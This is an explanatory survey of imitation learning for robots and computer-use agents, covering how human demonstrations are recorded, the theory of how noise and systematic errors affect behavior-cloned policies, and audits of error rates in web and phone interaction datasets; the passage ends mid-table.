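# Quality and Noise in Human Demonstrations Used to Train Agents

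## How agents learn from recordings of people, and how the recordings go wrong

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing it. Engineers use it to train robots and computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. To record a robot demonstration, an operator steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer logs data from its cameras and joints. Imitation learning goes back at least to the late 1980s, when a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van by copying a human driver.

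A system that copies people also copies their mistakes and those of the recording equipment. How much this matters depends partly on who made the recordings. Some demonstrators are trained robot operators or paid annotators, and others are people doing their ordinary jobs. In April 2026, Meta set out to record its own staff. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* described a tool that logs mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of US-based employees. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quoted the company as saying that agents for everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers. Meta suspended the program after workers protested and an internal leak exposed the collected information, according to Business Standard's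 *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

### From raw events to training examples

A raw log of mouse and keyboard events is poor training data. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints one in which a person opens the Windows search box, types "GITHUB" and clicks inside the search window. This takes 2.8 seconds and fills seventeen log entries. The first two record the left mouse button going down at screen position (886, 1068), on the taskbar, and coming up about a tenth of a second later. The third records a new window becoming active. The next twelve cover the six letters, with a press and a release for each, and some of these overlap because the person presses U four milliseconds before letting go of H. The last two record the click in the search window, where the mouse button comes up one pixel higher than it went down.

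Zhang and colleagues' parser merges each press and release into a click and joins the keystrokes into a string, which leaves three actions. Each action then needs an observation to go with it. The obvious candidate is the screen at the moment of the click, but there the cursor already sits on the button and gives the answer away. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, therefore go back to the point before the mouse began to move and take the last visually distinct frame. They also add a final frame with a "terminate" action, so that the agent learns when to stop. If the search were a whole task, these rules would turn it into four training examples:

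| Raw log entries | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Button down and up at (886, 1068) | File window and taskbar, before the cursor moves | click(886, 1068) |
| Twelve key presses and releases | Search box open | write("GITHUB") |
| Button down at (1015, 425), up at (1015, 424) | Search suggestions, before the cursor moves | click(1015, 425) |
| End of recording | Screen after the last click | terminate("success") |

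A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. The list of permitted actions limits what a trajectory can teach. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) can click, drag, scroll and type, and it can also wait, request a new screenshot or ask the user for information. A person working alone generates no mouse or keyboard event for asking the user, so a plain log contains no examples of that action.

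Robot recordings need less parsing, because the recorder samples everything at a fixed rate. For *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), operators recorded 250 demonstrations on a mobile two-armed robot at 30 frames per second. Each frame's observation contains images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint states of both arms and the velocity of the base. To control the robot, the operator moves a separate leader arm by hand. The leader's joint positions at each frame become the robot's target, and that target is the action paired with the observation. All the demonstrations share one task description, and annotators label individual frames with the current subtask. A standard demonstration lasts about a minute and a half, or roughly 2,700 observation-action pairs.

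Simpler tasks give shorter files. One grasp in *Open TeleDex* (2025) lasts 19.64 seconds and yields 491 timesteps at 25 per second, each with twelve joint values and an image from one overhead camera. Unlike the keyboard log, this format records every hesitation. At 30 frames per second, an operator who stops to think for one second adds thirty examples of standing still to the data, unless someone removes them.

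### Behavior cloning and how researchers test it

The learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does is its policy, usually written π. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, by ordinary supervised learning. Training searches for the policy with the lowest loss:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | s, g)]

Here s is the observation, g is the goal (usually a written instruction) and a is the action that the demonstrator took. θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(a | s, g) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, given that observation and goal, and E is the average over all recorded pairs. If the policy assigns the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the loss on that pair is about 0.1, and if it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

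The formula does not depend on whether a was the right action. Suppose 100 people face the same screen with the same goal, and 70 open the Format menu while 30 open the Insert menu. The loss is lowest for a policy that assigns probability 0.7 to Format and 0.3 to Insert, whichever menu is correct. For robot movements, which are continuous, many systems minimize the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements. This is the same loss if we assume that recorded movements scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. The squared distance is lowest when the policy predicts the average recorded movement.

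The easier way to test a trained agent is offline, by holding back some demonstrations and counting how often the agent's next action matches the person's. This penalizes an agent for taking a different but valid route, so Wang and colleagues list several acceptable actions for each step and accept any click inside a box around the target. A live test is more informative. The agent attempts the task, and researchers record its success rate, the share of attempts it completes. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), for instance, operators demonstrated plugging in a connector about 100 times from a regular grid of starting positions, and the robot then had to do it from random positions not in the training data.

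The standard live test for computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 369 desktop tasks. An agent carries out each task in real applications on a real operating system, and a script written for that task then checks the final state of the machine. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

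The successor benchmark is much harder. The same model completed 20.6% of its 108 workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Most trials of training data use weaker models and the older tasks, so the difference in score between models trained on two versions of a dataset is more informative than the absolute score.

Offline and live results can differ widely. One of Wang and colleagues' models chose an acceptable action in 79.1% of steps on held-out Windows and macOS tasks, but completed 29.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 15 steps. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap when a single wrong step can lead the agent into situations that no demonstrator recorded.

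### Four sources of error

Intent mismatch is a difference between the goal the demonstrator pursued and the goal attached to the recording. The search log above contains no goal, so Zhang and colleagues have a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, write a caption explaining the typing. The model describes it as an attempt to find and possibly open the GitHub Desktop program. If the person wanted the GitHub website, the training example would be wrong even though every recorded action was correct. The problem is worse in recordings of ordinary work, which run for hours with no marks where one task ends and the next begins. Paid annotators usually write down their own goals, but Wang and colleagues found some of these so vague that they had a model rewrite them.

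People also make errors when they are unfamiliar with the tool or interface. In the experiments for *Back to the Manifold* (2022), the operator faced the robot and steered its arm with a virtual-reality hand controller, so the commands were mirrored from the operator's point of view. Someone new to this arrangement will probably sometimes push the arm the wrong way. In software, people unfamiliar with the interface more often take a slow route than fail. Wang and colleagues concede that their annotators may not know the keyboard shortcuts or scripts that an expert would use.

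Slips and motor noise occur even when the person knows both the goal and the tool. The one-pixel drift between pressing and releasing the mouse button is motor noise. A slip is larger, such as typing a wrong letter or clicking the neighboring icon. Whether a slip reaches the training data depends on how the recording is processed. Zhang and colleagues' parser applies each Backspace and keeps only the final text, so corrected typing errors don't appear in the data. A wrong click remains in the log as an action even if the person later undoes it.

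Recordings can contain faults unrelated to the person's skill. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a robot policy of that name, describes one in BridgeData V2, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. In the original version, every demonstration began with an all-zero action, a command to do nothing. The trained policy often predicted zeros too, and the robot froze during tests. Dropping the first step of every demonstration fixed most of the freezing. RT-2-X, a proprietary policy used for comparison, had the same problem, but the researchers could not retrain it, so they used its second most likely action instead.

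The meaning of a zero varies between datasets. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a robot benchmark, six of the seven numbers in an action are changes in position or rotation, and the seventh is an absolute target for the gripper. A zero in the seventh number opens the fingers part-way, so a script that filled pauses with zeros would teach the robot to loosen its grip. Other faults are easier to catch. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (Azizi, Sla and colleagues, 2026) presents a recording pipeline that automatically identifies corrupted camera frames.

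### Random noise and systematic error

What an error does to the policy depends less on its source than on whether it repeats. Write a recorded movement as

a = a* + b + ε

where a* is the right movement for the situation, b is an error that recurs whenever the situation does, and ε is scatter that averages to zero. The scatter is random noise and b is systematic error. Averaging over n independent demonstrations shrinks the typical size of the scatter by a factor of √n and leaves b as it was. If operators scatter by 4 millimeters around the right grasping point, the average of 100 demonstrations is off by about 0.4 millimeters. If they all grasp 4 millimeters too far to the left, the average of 100 is off by 4 millimeters, and so is the average of a million.

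Clicks are slightly different because two buttons can't be averaged. Suppose one click in ten lands in the wrong place, and in a different wrong place each time. An agent that always takes its most probable action will still press the right button, while an agent that samples from its learned probabilities will misclick about as often as the people did. If most demonstrators press the same wrong button, both agents will learn to press it. The zeros in BridgeData V2 were a systematic error of this kind, so more recordings made the same way would not have reduced their share of the data.

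Noise cancels out only when there are many demonstrations of the same situation. If a dialog box appears in only one recording and the person made a mistake there, the policy has only that mistake to learn from. A large dataset can therefore still be vulnerable to noise in rare situations, even if it is robust to noise in common ones.

### Untidy demonstrations, and what the policy can see

A demonstration is untidy if it contains detours, pauses or mistakes that the person repairs, and harmful if it lowers the success rate of an agent trained on it. A demonstration can be one without the other. Wang and colleagues dropped the usual requirement that recordings be flawless, arguing that it limits an agent's ability to notice and repair its own errors. They use a model to check each step and do not train the agent on steps the model labels wrong or redundant. The written reasoning attached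 to later steps can still refer back to the error.

The toilet-cleaning project deliberately collected demonstrations of awkward situations. Fifty of its 250 demonstrations are corrections, in which an operator takes over from a policy trained on the first 200. The corrections last about two minutes each, longer than the standard demonstrations, and cover states that the first 200 did not include.

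Variety, like neatness, is an unreliable sign of quality in demonstrations. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that as the demonstrated paths become more varied, a policy's performance first rises and then falls. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) offers a reason, namely that covering more situations often makes the demonstrated actions harder for a policy to match.

Quality also depends on what the policy can observe. In *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), most of the robot data came from an operator who was in the same room as the robot and could see the scene directly, while the recording holds only camera images and joint angles. If such an operator steers around a cup hidden from the camera, the movement is correct, but the recording doesn't show the reason for it, and behavior cloning will blend it with the straight movements from recordings that look the same. The same problem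 occurs in software when a person types an invoice number remembered from ten screens earlier. Wang and colleagues give their agent the three most recent screenshots and a short text history, which may or may not include the number. *HABIT* (2026) stores video from a camera on the operator's head alongside video from the robot's cameras, which would at least let a researcher check what the operator saw that the robot's cameras missed.

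### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can show how far a cloned policy's errors may grow, but real recordings only partly meet its assumptions. Inspecting existing logs shows which errors occur and how often, but not how they affect an agent. Studies of demonstrators can trace errors to skill, interface or feedback, but few include training a policy. Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of error by deliberately damaging clean demonstrations, although artificial damage may not resemble the errors people make. Trials that filter, correct or annotate real recordings avoid that problem and get closest to the practical question, provided that the compared datasets differ in no other way. Reports from large projects cover training at the scale companies use, but those projects tend to change the data, the model and the training method together, which makes it hard to attribute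 the result to any one of them.

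## What theory says a cloned policy does with errors

### Averaging under squared loss

Squared loss leads a policy to the average recorded movement because the loss splits into two parts. For a prediction c and recorded movements a,

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] − c)²

The variance of the recordings, Var(a), does not depend on c, and the rest is zero when c equals their mean.

Averaging removes random noise at the rate of σ/√n only if the operators' errors are independent. Operators who learned from the same trainer, or who look through the same badly placed camera, tend to err in the same direction. If σ is the scatter of each operator's errors and r the correlation between two operators' errors, the typical error of the mean of n demonstrations becomes

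σ √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If demonstrations scatter by 4 millimeters and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the mean of 100 demonstrations is off by 1.32 millimeters, about as much as the mean of nine independent ones. With independent errors, it would be off by 0.4 millimeters. Recording more demonstrations barely helps, because the error never falls below 1.26 millimeters.

Averaging does harm when people take different routes that are both correct. Suppose half the demonstrators pass 30 centimeters to the left of an obstacle and half pass 30 centimeters to the right, with a scatter of 4 centimeters in each group. The average path runs through the obstacle, so the policy drives into it. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the lowest loss that such a policy can reach into the variance within each route and the variance between routes, which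 here come to 16 + 900 = 916. A policy that always passed on the left would never collide, but its loss would be 1,816 because it would be about 60 centimeters away from half the recordings. Minimizing the loss therefore produces the policy that collides, even with a million flawless demonstrations.

*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reproduced this with a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and the cloned policy pushed the block straight ahead.

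Such collisions seem less common when the choice is less evenly balanced. In the obstacle task of *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026), a policy that predicts a single movement failed through averaging in 7.0% of trials. Policies that predict a mixture of several bell curves failed this way in 0 to 2.5% of trials, but the rate was also 2.5% for a policy with just one bell curve.

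Evidence also suggests that averaging explains little of the difference between squared loss and newer methods. Many current robot policies are generative, which means they learn a distribution of movements and draw one from it. If they succeeded mainly by avoiding the mean, averaging several of their draws should make them perform much worse. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues in which this averaging left performance largely unchanged, and reports the same for larger policies that also take language instructions. A plausible reason is that a robot is seldom exactly between two routes. Once the arm has drifted a little to the left, most demonstrations that passed through that position continue to the left, so their mean does too.

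### Mixtures, and policies that outperform their demonstrators

For clicks and keystrokes, labeling recordings with the wrong instruction has the same effect as scattered misclicks. If 10 of 100 recordings labeled "Save this as a PDF" show someone printing the document, an agent that samples from its learned probabilities will print in 10% of its attempts, while an agent that always takes the most probable action will never print.

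A setting called temperature covers the range in between. At temperature τ, the agent raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities of 0.9 for saving and 0.1 for printing become 0.81 and 0.01, so after rescaling the agent prints in about 1.2% of attempts.

An agent can perform better than the people who trained it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions for this in a model where several experts answer the same kinds of inputs equally often and the learner has unlimited data. At a temperature of 1, the policy is the average of the experts, so its expected score is the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best expert's. At a low enough temperature, the policy can beat the best expert if and only if always taking its most probable action would. This condition holds for data from a single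 expert who sometimes answers at random, and for data from a group in which each member is right within one area and guesses everywhere else.

Sampling from a cloned policy at low temperature works like a plurality vote among the demonstrators, so the result depends on how their errors are distributed. Suppose a screen has five buttons and people press the right one 40% of the time. If the other presses are spread evenly, each wrong button gets 15%, and an agent that takes the most probable action is always right. If 45% of presses go to the same wrong button, perhaps because it was the right one in an older version of the program, the agent is always wrong, even though the demonstrators are just as accurate as before.

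Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained models on online games between players below a certain rating, without giving the models the rules. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The researchers suspect that stronger players' moves are too alike. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and much of the gain came from a few positions.

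In one simulation in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), each expert knew 20% of a set of facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, which a majority vote doesn't correct. The researchers explain that a model can still outperform the people it learns from if they contribute more data on the subjects they know well. Suppose there are two possible spreadsheet commands, and accountants choose the right one 90% of the time while designers choose it 10% of the time. If both groups record equally many spreadsheet tasks, the two commands tie. If accountants record 80% of the tasks, the right command gets 74% of the votes.

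### How one error leads to others

These results treat each situation separately, but in a real task an action changes what the agent sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the task. In the version given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost. If ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visited, then

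J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows four extra wrong steps out of twenty. If errors had no effect on later steps, the figure would be Tε = 0.2. The difference comes from when the errors happen and whether the agent can recover from them. In each row of this table, the policy matches the demonstrator on 99% of recorded steps:

| Where the policy errs | Chance of at least one error | Expected wrong steps out of 20 |
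|---|---|---|
| Only at the first step, with no recovery | 20% | 4 |
| Equally at every step, with no recovery | 18% | 2 |
| Equally at every step, with immediate recovery | 18% | 0.2 |
| Only at the last step | 20% | 0.2 |

These cases can have the same average loss. If one demonstrator in five forgets the attachment in a twenty-step email task, the share of wrong actions in the data rises by only one percentage point. But an agent that samples from the learned probabilities will send one email in five without its attachment.

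Ross and colleagues also give a bound that accounts for recovery. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total task loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's task loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε. Opening the wrong menu wastes a step or two, so u is small, whereas sending an email to the wrong client may make the rest of the task worthless. Here, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations may contain few of those.

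They therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger. The policy attempts the task, the demonstrator states the right action for every situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples. The corrections in the toilet-cleaning project, where an operator took over from a partly trained robot, serve a similar purpose.

More recent work shows that the quadratic growth is avoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed the logarithmic loss that language models and many computer-use agents already use. They bound the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an attempt, instead of the error rate per step. If Π is the set of candidate policies, n the number of demonstrations and R the total reward available, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

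8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

This bound does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. It also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. When the demonstrator's choices vary, even if all of them are acceptable, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving it then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues' experiments on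 a walking simulation and an Atari game agreed with the theory, but the demonstrators were trained programs.

### Imperfect experts

The guarantee also has a limited meaning when demonstrators make mistakes, because it compares the policy with the demonstrator as recorded, mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how much data a policy needs to match the demonstrator's error-free behavior. In their model, the demonstrator follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η at each step and a noise distribution ν otherwise:

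π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the error rate and H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, a 1% error rate multiplies the number needed by 1.25, and a 10% error rate multiplies it by about 10. For a 100-step task with a 10% error rate, the factor is about 46,000. The number needed starts to rise sharply roughly when a typical recording contains at least one error.

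This is compatible with the chess result, where a model could outperform a single expert who made random mistakes, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every kind of input regardless of the experts' mistakes. In Sriraman and colleagues' model, a mistake changes the rest of the recording. At an error rate of 10% per step, only 12% of twenty-step recordings contain no error. If mistakes are irreversible, the other 88% leave the correct path at some point, so its final steps become rare in the data. If people can undo their mistakes and return to the correct path, the loss should be much smaller.

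The exponential requirement applies even when the learner is given the exact values of η and ν. Without them, the correct behavior may be impossible to identify. Sriraman and colleagues prove that it can be recovered if the error-free demonstrator is deterministic, no single action makes up more than a share ρ of the noise, and η(1 + ρ) < 1. The last condition means that the right action is more common than any particular wrong one. On the screen with five buttons, where 60% of presses are wrong, spreading the wrong presses evenly gives a ρ of 0.25 and an η(1 + ρ) of 0.75. If one wrong button receives 45 of those 60 percentage points, ρ is 0.75 and the product is 1.05, so the condition fails.

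Even under these conditions, their efficient method has to ask the demonstrator about situations the learner reaches, much as DAgger does. It tolerates mistakes in the answers because they no longer determine which situations the learner sees. Asking these questions is difficult with recordings of ordinary office work, because the person has moved on to other work by the time anyone trains an agent.

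### Continuous movement

Robots face an additional problem because a policy that can match a click exactly will almost never match a joint angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth, consistent and free of mistakes. If an error of 0.1 millimeters grew by 10% per step, it would reach 0.7 millimeters after 20 steps and 1.4 meters after 100.

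This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody interferes, because the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its commands. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that the learner cannot distinguish using the available recordings. The corrections that keep one system steady throw the other off course, so any simple policy that imitates the demonstrator well will destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands worked better in the long run than any of the learned policies.

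Simchowitz and colleagues identify two ways to avoid exponential growth in error. The first is to collect demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path for plain behavior cloning to work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) turns this into advice for collecting data, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth.

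The second is to use a more complicated policy, such as one that predicts several actions and carries them out before observing again, which is called action chunking. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a policy that uses only the current state can grow as 2^H over H steps, while with sequences of k actions the bound is of order (k + 1)^(H/k). For twenty steps, that reduces the growth factor from about a million to 1,296 with sequences of five actions and to 121 with ten. The same reduction applies to a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from k steps earlier. The policy's latest errors may do less damage because the older observation predates them.

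### Consistent actions and varied situations

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* uses the problem of compounding errors to define what makes a dataset good:

quality = −D(ρ_policy, ρ_demonstrator)

Here ρ is the distribution of situations that a demonstrator or policy visits over a whole task, and D measures how much two distributions differ. A dataset is good if the policy trained on it visits the same situations as the demonstrator. Quality in this sense depends on the learning algorithm as well as the recordings, so a dataset that suits one algorithm may be poor for another.

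Two properties determine the result. Action divergence is the difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's choices in the same situation. Transition diversity is the variation in what happens after a given action, for example because an object sometimes slips. The paper proves that the difference in visited situations is at most

(1/H) Σ (H − t) × (action divergence at step t)

where t runs from 0 to H − 1. In a twenty-step task, this gives the first step twenty times the weight of the last.

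Demonstrators should therefore act consistently. The paper measures consistency by the entropy of their choices, which is 0 bits if everyone opens the same menu, 0.47 if 10% open another one, and 1 if they split evenly between two. Low entropy makes the actions easier to learn, but the policy will still make some errors. The recordings should also cover varied situations, so that the policy has examples of the ones its errors lead to.

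Variety and consistency conflict when the variety comes from the demonstrator. A demonstrator who improvises visits more situations but gives fewer and less consistent examples of each. The paper recommends getting variety from the surroundings instead, by starting from different positions or accepting some unpredictability in the equipment, while the demonstrator responds in the same way each time. This helps only until the examples are spread too thinly across situations. In the paper's tests with added noise, such a limit appeared on one of two tasks.

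In practice, consistency is hard to measure. The paper examined human demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a peg. There were 100 demonstrations from each of three groups of operators:

| Operators | Success rate of the trained policy | Variance of actions in similar situations | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
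| Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |

The worst data had the lowest variance. The researchers noticed that the operators who produced it grasped the nut in many different places, and they suspect that a measure based on single steps misses such differences in strategy. Demonstration length is a crude measure, but it tracked the success rate better than variance did here.

A more basic limitation is that the definition scores a policy on how faithfully it copies the demonstrations, and the analysis assumes that every demonstration succeeds. If all the annotators had the same wrong idea of where a setting is, their recordings would be consistent, and a policy that repeated the mistake would score well.

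### The imitation gap

An operator who steers around a cup hidden from the camera acts correctly but uses information that the policy lacks. The resulting loss of performance is called the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a robot that relies on sight to copy someone who also uses touch.

If a file is equally likely to be in either of two folders, demonstrators who put it there themselves will always open the correct one. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the policy learns to open each folder half the time. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this policy averaging, because the learner averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to the learner. A low temperature doesn't help. If 60% of the files were in the left folder, the agent would always open the left one and fail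 in the other 40% of cases.

The sensible strategy for an agent that doesn't know which folder holds the file is to open one and try the other if the file isn't there. None of the recordings shows this, because the demonstrators knew where the file was and never opened the wrong folder. A demonstrator who had forgotten the location would have produced longer and untidier recordings, but an agent trained on those recordings could learn to find the file every time.

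*IGDrivSim* (2024) demonstrates the effect in a maze. When the expert could see the whole maze and the learner only part of it, the learner never picked up the exploration it needed. Behavior cloning quickly reached the best possible score when both had the same restricted view.

The robot can also have information that the demonstrator lacks. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that a robot may record some sensory information more accurately and more often than a person can, and that experts with a partial view may give poor demonstrations. The recording then contains the data needed for a better decision, but the action paired with that data reflects what the person missed.

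Recordings with an imitation gap can look noisy because people appear to do different things in the same situation. More demonstrations won't average out these differences, and discarding the less common actions would remove correct ones. Adding the missing information to the observation would solve the problem, if someone knows what it is and the equipment can record it.

### How real demonstrators differ from the ones in the proofs

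Most of these proofs assume a demonstrator whose next action depends only on the current situation. But people follow plans, and keep following them for a while after the situation has changed. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) hypothesize that the demonstrations people give robots are narrowly distributed and strongly correlated over time, and that they use varied strategies. If so, the demonstrations lack the wide spread that would make plain cloning safe for continuous movements.

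To study this, they wrote programs that imitate these properties in simulated robot tasks and can generate unlimited data. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked. The difference shrank when the programs made a new random plan at every step, which suggests that persistent plans are part of the cause. It didn't disappear, so other causes, such as compounding errors, probably contribute.

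An obvious remedy is to show the policy what happened earlier, which should also narrow some imitation gaps. In these simulations, doing so lowered the training loss but could make the robot perform worse, possibly because successive actions are so similar that the policy learns to repeat its last one. In another test, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and Park and Levine have no definite explanation. The demonstrators were programs, so the results may not fully carry over to people. But they show that a lower loss or a larger dataset does not guarantee a better policy, even when the quality of the demonstrations stays the same.

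People's errors also depend on the situation, and they are likely to be most frequent in unfamiliar situations, which also have the fewest recordings. Suppose 40% of people press the same wrong button in an unusual dialog box. In datasets with 101 recordings of the dialog box, the wrong button is the majority choice about 2% of the time. With only three recordings, this rises to 35%.

In practice, situations rarely repeat exactly, so a policy has to pool similar ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for chess, where most positions after about the fifteenth move never recur. Their model apparently grouped similar positions well enough for the majority vote to work. A computer-use agent has to do the same with screenshots, and it may group two dialog boxes that look alike but require different answers.

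## Inspections of existing logs: which errors they contain and how many

In theory, the damage an error does depends on how often it recurs and in which situations, so it helps to know which errors real recordings contain. Researchers who build or reuse datasets of phone and web interactions sometimes check them for errors. The error rates they report vary widely, partly because some count whole demonstrations that failed, others count single wrong steps, and others count badly drawn boxes around buttons.

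### Web tasks that the demonstrators wrote themselves

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most thorough checks, which covered a widely used collection of tasks on 137 real websites. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, proposed tasks and then performed them with a tool that made them confirm each page element before choosing what to do with it. At the end they could revise the task description. The researchers then checked all 2,411 demonstrations to make sure that the description matched the actions, that the actions were correct and none were superfluous, and that the start and end points were consistent across tasks.

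They discarded 61 demonstrations (2.5%). Among the 2,350 they kept, they reworded 390 descriptions (17%) to fit the recorded actions and removed extraneous steps from 187 demonstrations (8%). Between 19% and 26% of all the demonstrations needed repair or removal, depending on how many had both problems. Mismatched descriptions were about twice as common as extraneous steps, even though the workers had invented the tasks and had a chance to correct the wording. Some of the 390 edits were probably minor, but the count doesn't separate descriptions that missed a detail from those that gave a different goal.

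The published dataset contains the repaired versions, but other faults remain. *UIPro* (2025), which trained a computer-use agent on several public datasets, reports that many of the saved web pages are incomplete and that the element the worker clicked is sometimes blank. Recordings also go out of date. *WebCanvas* (2024) tried Mind2Web tasks on the live websites about a year later, had to drop 96 because the sites had changed, and kept 542 after review.

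### Phone tasks that came from someone else

Android in the Wild is far larger, with about 715,000 demonstrations of some 30,000 distinct instructions. According to *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), the instructions came from crowdworkers, the dataset's makers, language models and technical documentation. Annotators then carried them out on emulated phones. They often had not written the task they were doing, so they had more opportunity to misunderstand it than the Mind2Web workers did.

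Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Android in the Zoo*, sampled 7,180 of these demonstrations to build a cleaner dataset called AitZ. Ten annotators checked the sample and judged that 28% of the demonstrations had not accomplished their instructions. For the instruction to check the Spotify app's settings, 13 of the 15 demonstrations never opened Spotify. Because this error is systematic, an agent trained on those demonstrations would probably not open Spotify either.

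The 28% does not apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers sampled only a few demonstrations of most instructions. Each instruction for Google's own apps, for example, has more than 2,000 demonstrations, of which they sampled five. Failures also seem to be concentrated in certain instructions. The sample covered 3,461 instructions, but AitZ, which keeps one successful demonstration per instruction, covers only 2,504. The other 957 apparently had no successful demonstrations in the sample, which is more than one would expect if failures were spread at random.

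Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AMEX*, had annotators judge single steps in a small part of the test set. The annotators first removed repeated and useless screenshots, so the results leave those out. They then judged both the recorded actions and the actions chosen by an agent that the researchers had trained on Android in the Wild and their own data:

| Demonstrations | Recorded actions judged correct | Agent's actions judged correct |
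|---|---|---|
| Sample of those where the agent often disagreed with the recording | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Random sample of the rest | 93.4% | 94.0% |

In the first group, the recordings of app installation and web shopping were the least accurate, with about 75% of actions correct. One type of error was marking a task as finished when it wasn't. An agent that copies this will stop too early. *UIPro* adds that some recordings repeat one action several times.

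An error rate of 6.6% per step in the second group is compatible with a failure rate of 28% for whole demonstrations. Demonstrations in this dataset average 6.5 steps, so if errors were independent, about 36% of demonstrations would contain at least one, and some of those would still succeed. Both checks come from researchers presenting their own new dataset, which gave them a reason to look for faults in the old one.

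### Disagreements that are not errors

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of about 15,000 phone tasks in 833 apps. Over a year, crowdworkers turned machine-written descriptions of app features into specific tasks. The researchers deliberately left typos and grammatical errors in the instructions because people often make them.

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, looked for flawed examples in this dataset. They flagged every example that three different agents all got wrong. A language model then named the cause and proposed a correction, and people checked a random sample of its proposals. The paper gives three categories:

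| Flaw | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
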